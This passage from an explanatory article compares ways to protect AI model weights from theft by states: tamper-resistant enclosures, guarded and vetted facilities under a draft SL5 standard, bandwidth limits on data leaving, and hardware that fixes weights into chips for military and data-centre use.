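If enclosures are this difficult, an owner might do better to keep attackers out of the room. Gekker and colleagues asked experts to score both approaches. A workshop of 14 people rated importance, seven others estimated effort, and the researchers calculated:

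cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing projects + 1))

A secure enclosure for weights scored 35.54 for importance and 0.03 for cost-effectiveness. Government background checks for sensitive staff scored 24.20 for importance and 0.48 for cost-effectiveness, which is 16 times the enclosure's score. However, the formula also lowers a proposal's score when other groups are already working on it, so the gap does not measure cost alone. The scores come from a small panel, and background checks are only one part of guarding a building.

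*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller version of the guarded building. The draft standard is meant to protect AI companies against the most capable states' operations, each with about 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion. It uses construction rules written for the rooms where US intelligence agencies handle secrets. The network would have no outside connections, staff would go through five tiers of vetting, and nobody would enter the most sensitive areas alone.

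The draft also limits how fast data can physically leave the area that holds the weights. At one megabit a second, for example, a thief would need 93 days to send out a one-terabyte model, but only 13 minutes to send out a 100-megabyte drone classifier. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only when the model is much larger than the output that must legitimately leave.

The draft requires tamper protection wherever an accelerator holds confidential data in plaintext, even in a secure building, because a vetted technician can still turn out to be a spy. Private companies may also not be able to vet people well enough without government help, according to the draft. The Pentagon already has security clearances and guarded facilities, so this approach should be cheaper for it than for a company starting from nothing.

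Guarded buildings are also expensive. In a 2025 proposal, the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that full-scale facilities at this level would cost tens of billions of dollars. That figure appears to cover entire AI data centres, so it can't be compared directly with a 5% surcharge for enclosures. IFP recommends building small pilot sites first and researching anti-tamper hardware at the same time.

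A Pentagon data centre would do better to spend first on guards and vetting, which protect existing GPUs. They also make a simpler enclosure useful, because a box that reliably shows tampering may be enough if guards can respond within minutes. Petrie and Aarne expect such a box to be quicker to develop, since it probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism.

A drone or vehicle has no guards after capture, so the enclosure alone has to protect the data and models inside. Its computer is easier to enclose than a data-centre GPU. A small AI module uses tens of watts, much like a hardware security module (HSM), and a 100-megabyte classifier needs a thousandth of the memory of a 100-gigabyte model. Most proposals focus on data-centre GPUs, but a small sealed module for weapons looks like a more achievable first product.

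### From paper to hardware

Owners can already buy Level 4 key stores and GPUs with confidential computing. A simpler form of licensing is also on the market. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which makes customers buy a licence to unlock certain processor features. AMD has announced an FPGA with a protective die over its back, but samples are not due until 2027.

The start-up Taalas builds a model's weights permanently into a chip's transistors. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes this approach as a "true physical moat", since nobody can copy the model as a file. That may deter a commercial rival, but the approach is poorly suited to equipment an enemy might capture. The weights stay in the silicon when the power is off, the owner can't erase them by deleting a key, and a laboratory can take as long as it needs to read them.

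The secure weight module is only a proposal. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to four years to develop tamper resistance against states, and think a complete module is probably several years from production. The sealed accelerator in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), also a proposal, would enclose an AI chip, its memory and a second processor that checks how the chip is used. Another essay for IFP estimates that a mature prototype would take three years and about $30 million, and argues that companies are unlikely to build one without outside funding. The government may already have some of the knowledge, as it has withheld certain anti-tamper techniques from industry because they are sensitive.
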